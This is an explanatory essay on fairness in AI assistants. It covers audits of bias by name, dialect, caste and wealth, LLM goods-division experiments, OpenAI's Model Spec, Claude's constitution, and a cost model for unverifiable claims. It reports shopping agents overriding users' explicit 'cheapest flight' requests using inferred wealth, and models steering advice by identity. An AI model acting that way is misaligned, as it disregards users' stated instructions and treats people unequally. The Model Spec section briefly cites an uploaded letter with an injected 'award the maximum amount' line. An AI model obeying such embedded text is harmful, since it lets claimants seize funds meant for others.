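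One defence of the agents is that people connect their inboxes so that an AI will take their circumstances into account. A rich traveller may prefer a direct flight in business class, and someone living from one pay cheque to the next probably wants the lowest fare. A user who asks only "Find me a flight" hasn't said which, so the agent has to guess, and the user's wealth is evidence of what they would prefer. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their experiment can't show whether users were worse off when they had stated no preference.

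The defence fails when the user asks for the cheapest flight. The user has already specified the goal, and their wealth doesn't change which flights cost least, so rich and poor users should see the same flights.

Even when the request is open, what a person can afford is a poor guide to what will benefit them. The agents recommended insurance with broader cover and lower deductibles (the amounts patients pay before the insurer contributes) to richer users. But richer users can pay an unexpected medical bill out of savings, which is a reason to buy less insurance. A large deductible is harder on poorer users, although they may be unable to afford the premium that would avoid it.

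Priyanshu and colleagues also object on privacy grounds, drawing on contextual integrity, the idea that personal information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. On this view, an agent that reads an email about a pension and uses it to pick a flight has done something wrong even if the user likes the flight. That seems too strict as a general rule, since a user might be glad if the agent noticed from an email that they use a wheelchair. A less drastic remedy would be for the agent to list the cheapest option beside anything more expensive and state its assumption about what the user wants, which would take the rich traveller a few seconds to read.

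The experiment used invented users at two extremes of wealth, and each made a single request. Gaps between people with more ordinary incomes may be smaller. An agent can also have financial information without acting on it much. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of trials but had a flight gap of only $13.

### Swapping names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025), an early OpenAI study of how chatbots treat their own users, used the term "first-person fairness" for fairness towards the person in the chat. Earlier work on fairness had mostly concerned third parties, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer screens by computer. The researchers thought this missed the typical use of ChatGPT, because people more often ask it to write their own CV than to judge someone else's.

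The team focused on names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, usually because its memory feature had stored it. The team took the opening messages of real chats and generated new answers to each, changing only the stored name. The names suggested the user's gender (male or female) and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white).

ChatGPT received a request for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's name was Anthony, it suggested engineering projects about 95% of the time. When the name was Ashley, it did so only about half the time.

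GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers. It judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would amount to a harmful stereotype, without knowing which name had produced which answer. (When the researchers told it, it called almost any difference a harmful stereotype.) Because answers vary by chance, they subtracted the pairs that went the opposite way:

net rate = P(pair fits the stereotype) − P(pair fits its reverse).

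If Ashley gets education projects 50% of the time and Anthony 5%, a random pair fits the stereotype 0.50 × 0.95 = 47.5% of the time and the reverse 0.50 × 0.05 = 2.5% of the time. The net rate is therefore 45%, if GPT-4o always recognises the stereotype. If both names got education projects half the time, both rates would be 25% and the net rate would be zero.

Such large effects were unusual. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and up to around 1% in some subject areas with older models. Writing stories had the highest rate of any task. Answer quality did not differ between groups. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o's judgements more than 90% of the time on gender, but less often on race.

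These rates are reassuring about stereotypes linked to names, but they cover less than they seem to. The overall average includes tasks, such as solving maths problems, that leave little room for stereotypes. The measure could also miss a gap in recommended prices, because recommending a $336 flight does not look like a harmful stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues point out that real groups also differ in how they write and what they ask about, which swapping names cannot capture.

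### Tone and the choice of cue

Later audits looked for subtler differences. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi et al., 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B with 30 requests for career advice, each sent as if from eight kinds of asker who differed in age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused anyone. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older US-born women, about one extra word for every two or three answers.

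This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The researchers compared 28 pairs of identities on four measures of tone for each of two models, which makes 224 comparisons. Even if identity had no effect, we would expect about 11 to appear significant at the 5% level. The researchers did not correct for this, and they describe their results as exploratory.

A much larger study casts doubt on how most audits signal identity in the first place. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two smaller models. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone had broken the law. The researchers signalled the asker's race in four ways:

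- a stored name, such as Tyrone;
- a stored statement, such as "User is a Black male";
- earlier conversations by a real user from the group;
- African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak.

The kind of cue affected the models' answers more than the race it signalled. Cues of the same kind changed the answers almost identically for Black and white askers, with a correlation of 0.98. Across different cues for the same group, the correlation was only 0.66, although these cues should have had similar effects if the models were responding to race itself.

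In eight of the study's nine combinations of model and topic, at least one cue led to higher results for Black askers while another led to higher results for white askers. A researcher who used a single cue would find a difference in the opposite direction from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

One reason is that models rarely infer identity from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the asker's race, it recognised Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Cues also come with other differences, such as longer prompts or simpler sentences. The small model OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a writer was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it was apparently reacting to the language itself.

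Under the four-part test, both reactions are faults, because a request in dialect contains the same facts as one in standard English. But they call for different remedies, since deleting names and racial labels from a prompt would not help a user whose grammar changes the answer. OpenAI's low rates therefore can't replace a test of dialect, especially since names were among the cues that produced the smallest racial differences in the larger study.

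### Assumptions about money in India

A model can also fill gaps in a request with guesses based on identity. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o for financial advice on behalf of fictional Indians. Their profiles varied in traits such as gender, age, education and employment, but did not mention wealth. GPT-4o also had to estimate each person's wealth, savings and monthly income before and after following the advice. The table shows the sum of these three estimates.

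| Estimated resources, in rupees | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice, average | 165,400 | 264,700 | 60.1% |
| Before the advice, median | 25,000 | 27,000 | 8.0% |
| After the advice, average | 263,600 | 386,900 | 46.8% |
| After the advice, median | 100,000 | 120,000 | 20.0% |

The averages overstate the gap for a typical profile because a minority of very high estimates raise them, especially for people aged 70, where the gap between men and women was also particularly large. The median gap is smaller but grows after the advice.

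Assuming that a woman in India has less money than a man is a bad basis for advice, because the model could ask her what she has. The assumption could be statistically reasonable, since men there own more on average, but a woman with 500,000 rupees may then receive advice meant for somebody with little to invest. A second model compared the answers and found that women more often received suggestions about cautious saving, community support and working from home, while men received more about investing and starting businesses. Simple keyword counts showed little difference in topics, so the contrast may lie more in emphasis.

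Caste had a similar effect. After the advice, GPT-4o's estimates for members of the Scheduled Castes, historically excluded as "untouchables", were 114,000 rupees lower than for people in the General category. When profiles left caste out, the estimates were close to those for the General category.

When Mahajan added the person's home district, the average gender gap before the advice fell to 2.5%. She concludes that the model relies less on gender when the prompt includes where someone lives. But the profiles with districts appear to have included only young adults, so the absence of older people may explain much of the drop.

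*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on questions about pay and freelance prices in India's technology sector. It varied one trait at a time, including caste, religion, region, disability and whether the person came from a city or a village. The recommended figures differed by 20.2% on average between otherwise identical prompts.

Like Lukk's averages for the aid appeals, this one does not show which group came out ahead, so Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between prompts) to 1 (the same ranking every time). Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, had the largest gaps, at 37.9%, but a consistency of only about 0.12. Claude Opus 4.7 had smaller gaps, at 12%, and the highest consistency, at 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

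An unstable model gives people arbitrary advice, but the errors partly cancel out across a group. A model with a stable ranking can do a group more damage even when the gaps are smaller, because the same people lose each time. In one of the steadier patterns, several models recommended lower figures to users who mentioned an intellectual disability than to equally qualified users who mentioned having no disability.

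### Counterfactual fairness and its limits

These audits are based on counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three other researchers proposed in 2017. A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. The original definition relies on a causal model of how group membership affects the other facts about someone. In such a model, turning a woman into a man might also change her work history and income. Chatbot audits usually use a simpler version, changing only the identity cue in the request.

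Let *a* be the asker's identity and *x* everything else in the request. The simpler version requires that

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′)

for any two identities *a* and *a*′, where *f* is again the spread of answers over many runs. In other words, it treats every change of identity as an irrelevant change.

This is the right standard for many questions, and Tonneau and colleagues deliberately chose ones whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender. It is too strict for others. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of compulsory military service in the United States, where the draft applies to men but not to women. If a chatbot tells a man and a woman the same thing about their obligations, it misinforms one of them. The researchers tested ten models and found that the ability to draw such distinctions is separate from what other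 fairness tests measure, and that existing methods of reducing bias can weaken that ability.

A more suitable condition allows identity to matter only through facts that bear on the request. Let *r*(*x*, *a*) be those facts, such as which law applies to the asker or which diseases they can get. Then

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′) whenever *r*(*x*, *a*) = *r*(*x*, *a*′).

Changing the asker from a man to a woman may change the answer to a question about the draft, because the relevant facts change, but the answer to a question about the cheapest flight must stay the same. Like the earlier formulas, this one doesn't specify which facts are relevant, but a tester can often avoid that dispute by stating the facts outright. If a request for financial advice includes the asker's income, savings and plans, giving men and women different advice is much harder to justify.

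### Four requests from one person

Suppose Nadia, a 62-year-old woman who works as a nurse in Colorado, sends an AI four requests.

| Request | Age | Sex | Place | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cancer screenings am I due for? | Relevant | Relevant | Relevant | Rarely relevant |
| My employer won't pay me for overtime. Is that legal? | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| How should I invest $50,000 for my retirement? | Relevant | Disputed | Relevant | Irrelevant if she states her income and pension |
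| What is the cheapest flight from Denver to Chicago? | Relevant only to age-based fares | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

Nadia's age and sex help determine which cancers she should be screened for and how often. Her sex matters because it indicates which organs she has, so a model that knows she has had a hysterectomy should rely on that instead. Where she lives matters because official guidelines and available services differ between countries.

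When a worker asks whether her employer owes her overtime, the answer depends on her location, because US states add their own rules to the federal ones. It also depends on her profession, because federal law exempts some salaried professionals from overtime pay. Her age and sex don't affect the answer. A model that ignored her job in order to be fair could get the law wrong.

Age is relevant to the investment because someone who will soon need the money has less time to recover from a fall in the market. The relevance of sex is harder to judge. Women live longer than men on average, so Nadia's savings may have to last longer, but her own health and family history are better evidence of how long she will live than a group average. A longer retirement is also usually a reason to seek more growth, so it can't justify the cautious saving that GPT-4o tended to suggest to women in the Indian study.

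The flight request already includes the departure city, so knowing where Nadia lives adds nothing. Her age matters only if it qualifies her for a discounted fare, and her salary as a nurse doesn't matter.

### What the law forbids in credit and hiring

The law makes some of these judgements for lenders and employers. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. It also restricts the use of age, with some exceptions. Federal employment law forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and protects disabled people and workers aged 40 or over. An employer may require a particular sex, religion or national origin when the job genuinely requires it, but never a particular race.

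Laws against discrimination can apply even when a trait is useful evidence. A lender may consider an applicant's income and credit history, but may not charge an applicant more for being a man, even if men as a group repay less reliably. A bank that lets a language model set loan terms is still responsible for following the law.

These statutes apply less clearly to general advice. If a chatbot tells a woman to ask for a lower salary than it tells an equally qualified man to, her pay may suffer as much as if an employer had discriminated against her, but the chatbot has made no hiring decision. The statutes also don't treat wealth as a protected trait, so they would not stop a shopping agent from steering richer users towards more expensive flights.

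## Stated purposes, instructions and claims that cannot be checked

An AI should often divide money differently depending on what the money is for, but rarely because of the asker's sex or salary. If a town council asks an AI to divide $30,000 among three bakeries, for example, the split should depend on whether the council is awarding prizes in a baking competition, relieving hardship after a flood, or investing in local businesses.

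| | Hugo | Mei | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' score | 92 | 78 | 85 |
| Uninsured flood damage | $5,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| Extra sales per dollar invested | $1.20 | $1.50 | $1.10 |
| Share of a prize fund | $20,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Share of a hardship fund | $2,500 | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Share of an investment budget | $10,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The prize fund pays $20,000 for first place and $10,000 for second. The hardship fund pays half of everyone's damage, because it has $30,000 and the damage totals $60,000. The investment budget goes where each dollar adds the most sales, with a limit of $20,000 per bakery.

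The facts about the bakers are the same in all three cases, but a different baker comes first under each fund. Desert is the natural principle for a prize, need for hardship relief, and greatest total benefit for an investment. The council has authority over the money, so it may choose among these purposes, and the AI can follow the council's choice without agreeing that it was best. Sam has no such authority, so if he writes to the council's AI that the money is really for flood relief, the AI should treat this as a claim and check it against what the council has said.

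### What a purpose cannot justify

A decision-maker can set a purpose only for money that is theirs to give. If the council announced a competition and the bakers entered on those terms, it owes Hugo the first prize and can't turn the prize fund into a hardship fund after the judging, however badly the flood hurt Sam. The same limit applied when the three tenants' $900 turned out to be a refund.

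A purpose also can't make wrongful discrimination acceptable. Suppose the council says the fund exists to support bakers born in the town, and Mei was born abroad. Birthplace is relevant, but only because the council wrote it into the purpose. Any exclusion could pass a test of relevance this way, so the purpose itself needs a justification.

Some funds for particular groups have a good reason for the restriction. A fund that buys visual alarms for deaf bakers is limited to deaf people because they have a cost that other bakers don't. That kind of reason doesn't support excluding people born elsewhere from flood relief, because their birthplace doesn't make the damage any cheaper to repair. The law may forbid a criterion even when the decision-maker has a sincere reason for it, and a government's purposes must be constitutional, as the ruling on the cancelled humanities grants showed.

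### What models do when told only to be fair

Many requests give no purpose beyond fairness. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested how three models from 2024 handle such requests. The researchers randomly generated thousands of problems, typically with 15 indivisible goods and five people, and listed how much each person valued each good. They told the models to divide the goods "fairly", without defining the word, and to return only the division, without reasoning.

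The researchers scored each division on total benefit, as a percentage of the highest possible total, and on envy. The envy score uses the weaker test from the example of Ruth and Omar, in which removing one item from the envied bundle must be enough to end the envy. Suppose Ruth values her own goods at 30 and Omar's at 120, including a clock she values at 20, more than any of his other goods. Without the clock, she values Omar's goods at 100, so her own are worth 30% as much to her. A division's envy score is the lowest such percentage for any pair of people, capped at 100%.

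| | Envy score (higher means less envy) | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

Maximum Nash welfare is a conventional algorithm that picks the division with the largest product of everyone's payoffs. One very small payoff makes the whole product small, so the algorithm avoids leaving anyone with almost nothing. Its total benefit was six to eight percentage points lower than the models', but its divisions always passed the envy test.

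The models' divisions favored people who reported large numbers. In the typical problem, one person's values could add up to 450 and another's to 1,050. When Cookson and colleagues let these totals differ more, the envy scores fell rapidly while total benefit stayed high. When there were exactly as many goods as people, however, the models were more likely to give everyone one item, even if this was wasteful.

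The models also did better at avoiding envy in 4,835 real problems from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods. Spliddit gives each user 1,000 points to spread over the goods, so nobody can gain by reporting higher values for everything. The equal totals can't fully explain the improvement, because the models did better on these problems than on random ones with equal totals.

The researchers then explicitly asked the models to apply the envy test. When they defined it as a standard of fairness, envy fell, but the models still put total benefit first as the gap between people's totals grew. When they presented the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods, GPT-4o and Gemini met it regardless of the totals, but Claude still favoured total benefit. Cookson and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants a particular criterion should state it as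 a formula and avoid the word "fair", because that word brings in the model's own ideas of fairness.

Newer models that can reason before answering may follow such instructions better. But a decision-maker who can write the criterion as a formula can give it to a conventional algorithm instead. Cookson and colleagues suggest using the language model for what the algorithm can't do, such as identifying from the descriptions that two goods are substitutes.

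### Heirlooms, machines and the layout of a table

Cookson and colleagues also changed the setting in the prompt, describing the goods as objects for people, heirlooms for siblings after a parent's death, or machines for teams in a company. The divisions had almost the same levels of envy and total benefit in all three settings.

The settings suggest different purposes, so this steadiness is less of a virtue than it would be if only their vocabulary differed. A company usually buys machines to increase its output, so it makes sense to give each one to the team that will get the most from it. Siblings dividing their mother's belongings may care more that nobody feels cheated. The models' tendency to favour total benefit therefore suits the company better than the family. It is hardest to defend in the family's case when one sibling gets more just by putting higher numbers on everything.

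The models' behavior can be defended, because the only goal in every prompt was to be fair, and one line about siblings gives little information about what this family wants. A model that guessed a family's wishes from the word "heirloom" would be making the same kind of assumption that caused trouble when shopping agents guessed what rich users wanted. Cookson and colleagues expect that more context could change the result. They suggest that a model might put more weight on fairness if the siblings have a history of rivalry, and more on total benefit if they get on well.

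The experiment can't show whether a model ignored the setting or considered it and judged it insufficient reason to change the division. A tester could find out by stating the purpose outright, for example that the company wants the highest output or that the mother wanted her children to receive shares they would value equally. If the divisions stayed the same, the model would be ignoring something it should respond to.

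The models did respond to the layout of the numbers, which should make no difference. By default, each line of the prompt listed one person's values for all the goods. When each line instead listed everyone's values for one good, Claude and Gemini chose divisions with higher total benefit and more envy, while GPT-4o's scores hardly changed.

Cookson and colleagues' explanation is that the person who values the clock most is easier to find when everyone's values for it are on the same line. The layout can therefore change how much envy a division leaves, even if nobody intended it to. This effect also makes the original scores harder to interpret, because a model that falls short of the greatest total may be trying to limit envy or may have failed to find the best division.

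### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should treat purposes and instructions. The October 2025 version ranks instructions by source (OpenAI, 2025). The Spec's fixed rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI, from the developer who builds an application, and from the user. Default guidelines come last, and context alone can override them.

For a housing charity, this ranking settles many disputes about purpose. The charity is the developer, so its system prompt can require the capped rule for rent debts. A caseworker is a user, so she can't replace that rule with one that favours her cousin. Claiming to be the charity's director doesn't give her that power, because an instruction's authority depends on the type of message it appears in. If a tenant's uploaded letter includes "award the maximum amount", the model should treat those words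 as part of the letter, with no authority.

OpenAI gives developers wide latitude, reasoning that those who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. This argument fits a shop with an unhelpful chatbot, whose customers can leave, but it is weak for many allocations. A tenant who needs the only hardship fund in town can't go elsewhere, and grant applicants may never learn that a model judged them.

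The Spec has some limits that protect such people. OpenAI commits not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and the fixed rules are meant to prevent violations of the law. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* also lists an "Uphold fairness" rule in the February 2025 version, outside the user-level rules. Under that rule, the model should consider relevant context, treat similar cases consistently and avoid discriminating by protected traits such as race. The requirement to treat similar cases consistently has the gap that Hart identified, since somebody still has to decide which similarities matter.

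When no instruction settles a moral question, such as whether Grace's gambling should count against her, the model should by default set out the main views without choosing one. It shouldn't take it upon itself to enforce morality. It may object to an unfair rule or refuse to apply an illegal one, but it shouldn't secretly pay tenants what it thinks they deserve.

#### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a case. The revision groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attention to the circumstances of the people affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model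 Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), which matters for claimants who aren't in the conversation.

The most relevant addition is a section on context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, describes several of its principles:

- The model should not use information "merely because it is available".
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
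- A preference it inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority.
- If users ask how it used their information, it should answer fully and accurately.

An agent that follows these principles would not show expensive flights to a rich traveller who asked for the cheapest. It could still use the traveller's wealth to interpret an open-ended request, but would have to admit this if the traveller asked.

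Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared two versions of the Spec and found that the commitments on exclusion and other serious harms were unchanged and the ranking of instructions was essentially the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases. Dividing money between two people with good claims is one such case. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the text is weak evidence of how they behave.

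### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on fixed rules than OpenAI's Spec. In it, an "operator" is an organisation that deploys Claude, such as the housing charity. Claude should treat an operator's instructions much as an employee treats those of a reasonably trusted employer, and follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets.

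The charity could therefore tell Claude to ignore applications received after Friday without explaining why. An instruction to ignore applications from one neighbourhood would need a much better reason, since it could easily be a way to exclude an ethnic group. The constitution also rules out helping an operator illegally discriminate against users based on protected characteristics. But claimants often aren't users. People like the humanities grant applicants would depend on the constitution's more general concern for third parties.

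Claude usually can't verify who is writing or why. The constitution advises Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message in that context, and to choose the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. A stated reason can change the answer even without proof, because it makes some explanations of the request more likely.

Under the constitution, Claude should also apply more scrutiny to requests that relax its caution than to requests that increase it. This is sensible for dangerous information, where wrongly refusing is usually less harmful than wrongly helping. It is less useful when dividing a fixed sum, because caution towards one claimant means more money for another. If Tom warns the charity that Grace is a fraud, believing him would give him a larger share at her expense, even though it may look like the careful choice.

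### One reply to everyone who sends the same message

The constitution's advice can be turned into a calculation. Suppose a tenant writes to the charity's AI, "I will be evicted on Friday unless you pay $600 today." Let *p* be the share of people sending this message who are telling the truth. Let *b* be the benefit of paying someone whose claim is true, and *c* the loss from paying someone whose claim is false. If the AI gives everyone the same reply, paying does more good than refusing when

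*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

Suppose the charity values preventing an eviction at $3,600, and could otherwise use the $600 to do $600 worth of good. Paying a truthful tenant then brings a net benefit, *b*, of $3,000, and paying a liar loses $600, if the liar's own gain counts for nothing. The threshold is 600 ÷ 3,600, or one sixth, so the charity should pay if more than one sender in six is truthful.

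The threshold is higher when the benefit is smaller. If the $600 would only save a tenant $800 in late fees and other costs, *b* is $200 and the threshold rises to 75%. The threshold also depends on how much good the money would do for other claimants. If the charity is so short of funds that $600 would do $1,800 of good elsewhere, the net benefit of preventing the eviction falls to $1,800 and the loss from a false claim rises to $1,800, so at least half of the senders would have to be truthful.

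Some claims are safe to accept even from strangers, because a lie would do almost no damage. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Spec, a user with simple needs mentions that money is tight and asks about upgrading from the free version of ChatGPT. The model should say that the free version may be enough, advice that would do little harm if the user were actually rich. A false claim can do far more damage when an agent that pays bills automatically receives an invoice with new bank details. According to KIberblick, the revised Spec tells the agent to ask before paying, since a payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

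The formula leaves out how gains and losses are distributed. A liar is to blame, but the loss falls on other tenants who would have received the money. If the charity gives priority to the worst-off, it should weigh a loss to someone close to homelessness more heavily than an equal loss to someone with savings.

### What happens when people learn that the claim pays

The share of truthful senders depends partly on the policy. Once the charity pays everyone who mentions an eviction on Friday, tenants have a reason to mention one, and a successful message can spread online within hours. A clerk might notice the hundredth identical letter, but a model that handles each message in a separate conversation won't unless someone gives it a record of the others.

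Suppose 100 tenants a month really face eviction, and they all say so. The next table shows what happens as more people copy the message, if the charity has enough money to pay them all.

| False claims per month | Truthful share, *p* | Benefit from true claims | Loss from false claims | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | $300,000 | $6,000 | +$294,000 |
| 100 | 50% | $300,000 | $60,000 | +$240,000 |
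| 500 | 17% | $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| 900 | 10% | $300,000 | $540,000 | −$240,000 |

To decide whether the policy is safe, a charity should estimate what *p* will be after people have adapted to it. It can't assume that *p* will stay at the 91% it would measure in the first month. The later value depends on how many people hear about the policy, how many of them are willing to lie, and what happens to those who are caught. Many people won't lie for $600, so *p* need not fall to 10%.

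### Evidence, caps, questions and referral

The charity can raise *p* by requiring evidence. Suppose 80 of the 100 truthful tenants can upload a court notice, and 1% of the 900 people making false claims can forge one. The charity would then pay 80 truthful tenants and nine forgers, so about 90% of the people it pays would be truthful. Its net result would improve from a loss of $240,000 to a gain of $234,600.

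Checking a random sample may be enough if a false claim has a cost. Let *q* be the chance of a check and *d* what a person loses if caught, such as access to the fund in future. Someone who cares only about money gains nothing by lying when

(1 − *q*) × 600 < *q* × *d*.

If *d* is $1,800, the charity has to check just over a quarter of the claims. However, a penalty may not deter desperate people who have little left to lose, and a penalty for an honest mistake could be worse than the original problem.

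A cap limits the damage from believing a false claim. The charity might pay $100 now, if that persuades the landlord to wait a week, and the remaining $500 when the notice arrives. If the extra week is worth $1,000 to a truthful tenant, *b* is $900 and *c* is $100, so the first payment is worthwhile when more than 10% of senders are truthful. The reward for lying falls from $600 to $100, which should also reduce the number who try.

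The AI can ask for details such as the landlord's name and the date of the hearing. An honest tenant can easily provide these, but asking for them protects less well than it used to, because a liar can have another AI invent a consistent story. The answers are more useful if the charity can check them against court records or by calling the landlord. When the asker makes a claim about another person, the AI should try to hear from that person. For example, if Omar says that Ruth promised to give up the clock, the AI should ask Ruth before giving it to him.

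Large or irreversible decisions are better referred to a caseworker who can check facts that the AI can't. The AI should say what it could not verify and how the allocation would change if the claim were false. Referral takes time, so it helps the tenant facing eviction on Friday only if someone answers before then.

### When proof is hardest for those in greatest need

The main objection to demanding evidence is that the people who most need help are often the least able to provide any. A tenant who has fled a violent partner may have left her papers behind. Others may be unable to read the notice, have no phone to photograph it, or have been too ill to open their post. The 20 truthful tenants without a court notice are therefore unlikely to be a random fifth of the 100, and a rule meant to stop liars could exclude the worst-off.

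Taking everyone's word produces $300,000 of benefit minus $600 for each false claim. Requiring the notice produces $240,000 minus an average of $6 for each false claim, because only 1% of them succeed. The two policies do equally well at about 100 false claims a month. Below that, taking everyone's word does more good, even though some of the money goes to liars. If the charity counts the loss to the 20 tenants double because they are worse off, the break-even point rises to about 200.

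A charity that can't estimate how many claims are false could check a random sample before requiring proof from everyone. It could also accept several kinds of evidence, such as a letter from a doctor or a call from a shelter, and let the AI help tenants find a suitable one. If the charity can look up a hearing in the court's records, it has little reason to ask the tenant for proof of it.

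## Order, wording and answer format

The order of a list, the name of a fund and the layout of an answer are usually no reason to give any claimant more. Some changes of wording look just as trivial but do alter somebody's claim, and experiments on people help distinguish changes that affect a claim from those that don't.

A game's name affects how people play when they have to guess what someone else will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by betraying the other. More people cooperate when the experimenter calls it the "Community Game" rather than the "Wall Street Game". The friendlier name could make people kinder or just lead them to expect the other player to cooperate.

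In the dictator game, only one player makes a decision, so that player has no one else's move to predict. Economists ran three large experiments, one in person and two online, in which they changed the name of the game and, in one case, the label on the dictator's action. Neither change significantly affected how much people gave. Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), in *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game*, found the same contrast with the prisoner's dilemma.

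### Wording that changes whose money it is

In *Mine, Ours or Yours?*, Bergh and Wichardt (2018) found that a different kind of wording had a large effect. They gave 276 students at Lund University in Sweden one of three sets of standard instructions for dividing 100 kronor (about $10) between Person A and an anonymous Person B. They also asked the students whether A's task was to give away A's own money or to divide a sum between two people.

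| Instructions | Saw the task as dividing a sum | Average given to B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 100 kronor, and can keep the money or give some to B | 48% | 35% |
| A gets 100 kronor, and has to distribute it between A and B | 63% | 39% |
| A has to distribute 100 kronor between A and B | 70% | 52% |

The difference between 35% and 39% could be due to chance, but the third group clearly gave more than the other two. The words "Person A gets 100 kronor" therefore mattered more than the choice between "give" and "distribute".

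Bergh and Wichardt think the students were unsure which social rule applied and took the instructions as a clue. They write a person's total reward from giving an amount *s* as

*u*(*s*) + Σ *p*ₖ*φ*ₖ(*s*),

where *u* is the value of the money kept, *p*ₖ is the chance that the situation is of type *k*, and *φ*ₖ is how good or bad the person would feel about giving that amount in such a situation. Telling A that the money is A's own raises the chance that keeping it is acceptable.

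This experiment took place in one classroom, and only 20 of the answers led to payment. Other experiments have described the recipient as the original owner of the money, so that the dictator decides how much to take. Keser and Späth (2021), in *Charitable Giving*, found that people left more to a charity when the choice was described this way, but several other teams found no such effect. Ownership matters more reliably when somebody has earned the money. Bergh and Wichardt cite an experiment in which dictators who had earned the money gave nothing.

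Changing a game's name changes nothing in the four-part test, but a sentence that gives A the money can change A's claim to it. Similarly, an AI should divide $900 among three tenants the same way whether it is asked to "share out the $900" or "distribute the $900". The question "Leila has received $900; how much should she pass on to Tom and Grace?" describes a different situation, because Leila may own the money. A tester who wants to vary only the verb should state in every version whose money it is.

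### Ten division problems

Hosseini and Khanna compared people and models on ten problems that the economists Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe gave people in a 2007 study. Each problem has two or three people and three to six indivisible goods, and three of the problems also include some money. The prompt asked for the fairest allocation and said there were no correct answers. The four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

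In one of the problems, with names added for the people and goods, the valuations are as follows.

| | Bicycle | Camera | Guitar | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Paul | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Rosa | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

People's four most common answers were:

| Nina gets | Paul gets | Rosa gets | Payoffs | Principle satisfied | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | bicycle | camera, vase | (45, 45, 45) | Equality of outcome, helping the worst-off | 26.2% |
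| camera | guitar | bicycle, vase | (47, 48, 43) | Envy-freeness | 26.2% |
| camera | bicycle | guitar, vase | (47, 45, 52) | Helping the worst-off | 12.7% |
| camera | bicycle, guitar | vase | (47, 93, 20) | Greatest total benefit | 9.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude most often proposed the envy-free division, while Llama and Gemini most often proposed the one with the greatest total, which leaves Rosa with 20. The next table covers all ten problems. An answer can satisfy several principles or none.

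| | Equality of outcome | Envy-freeness | Helping the worst-off | Greatest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7% | 43.8% | 34.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% | 40.9% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7% | 51.1% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
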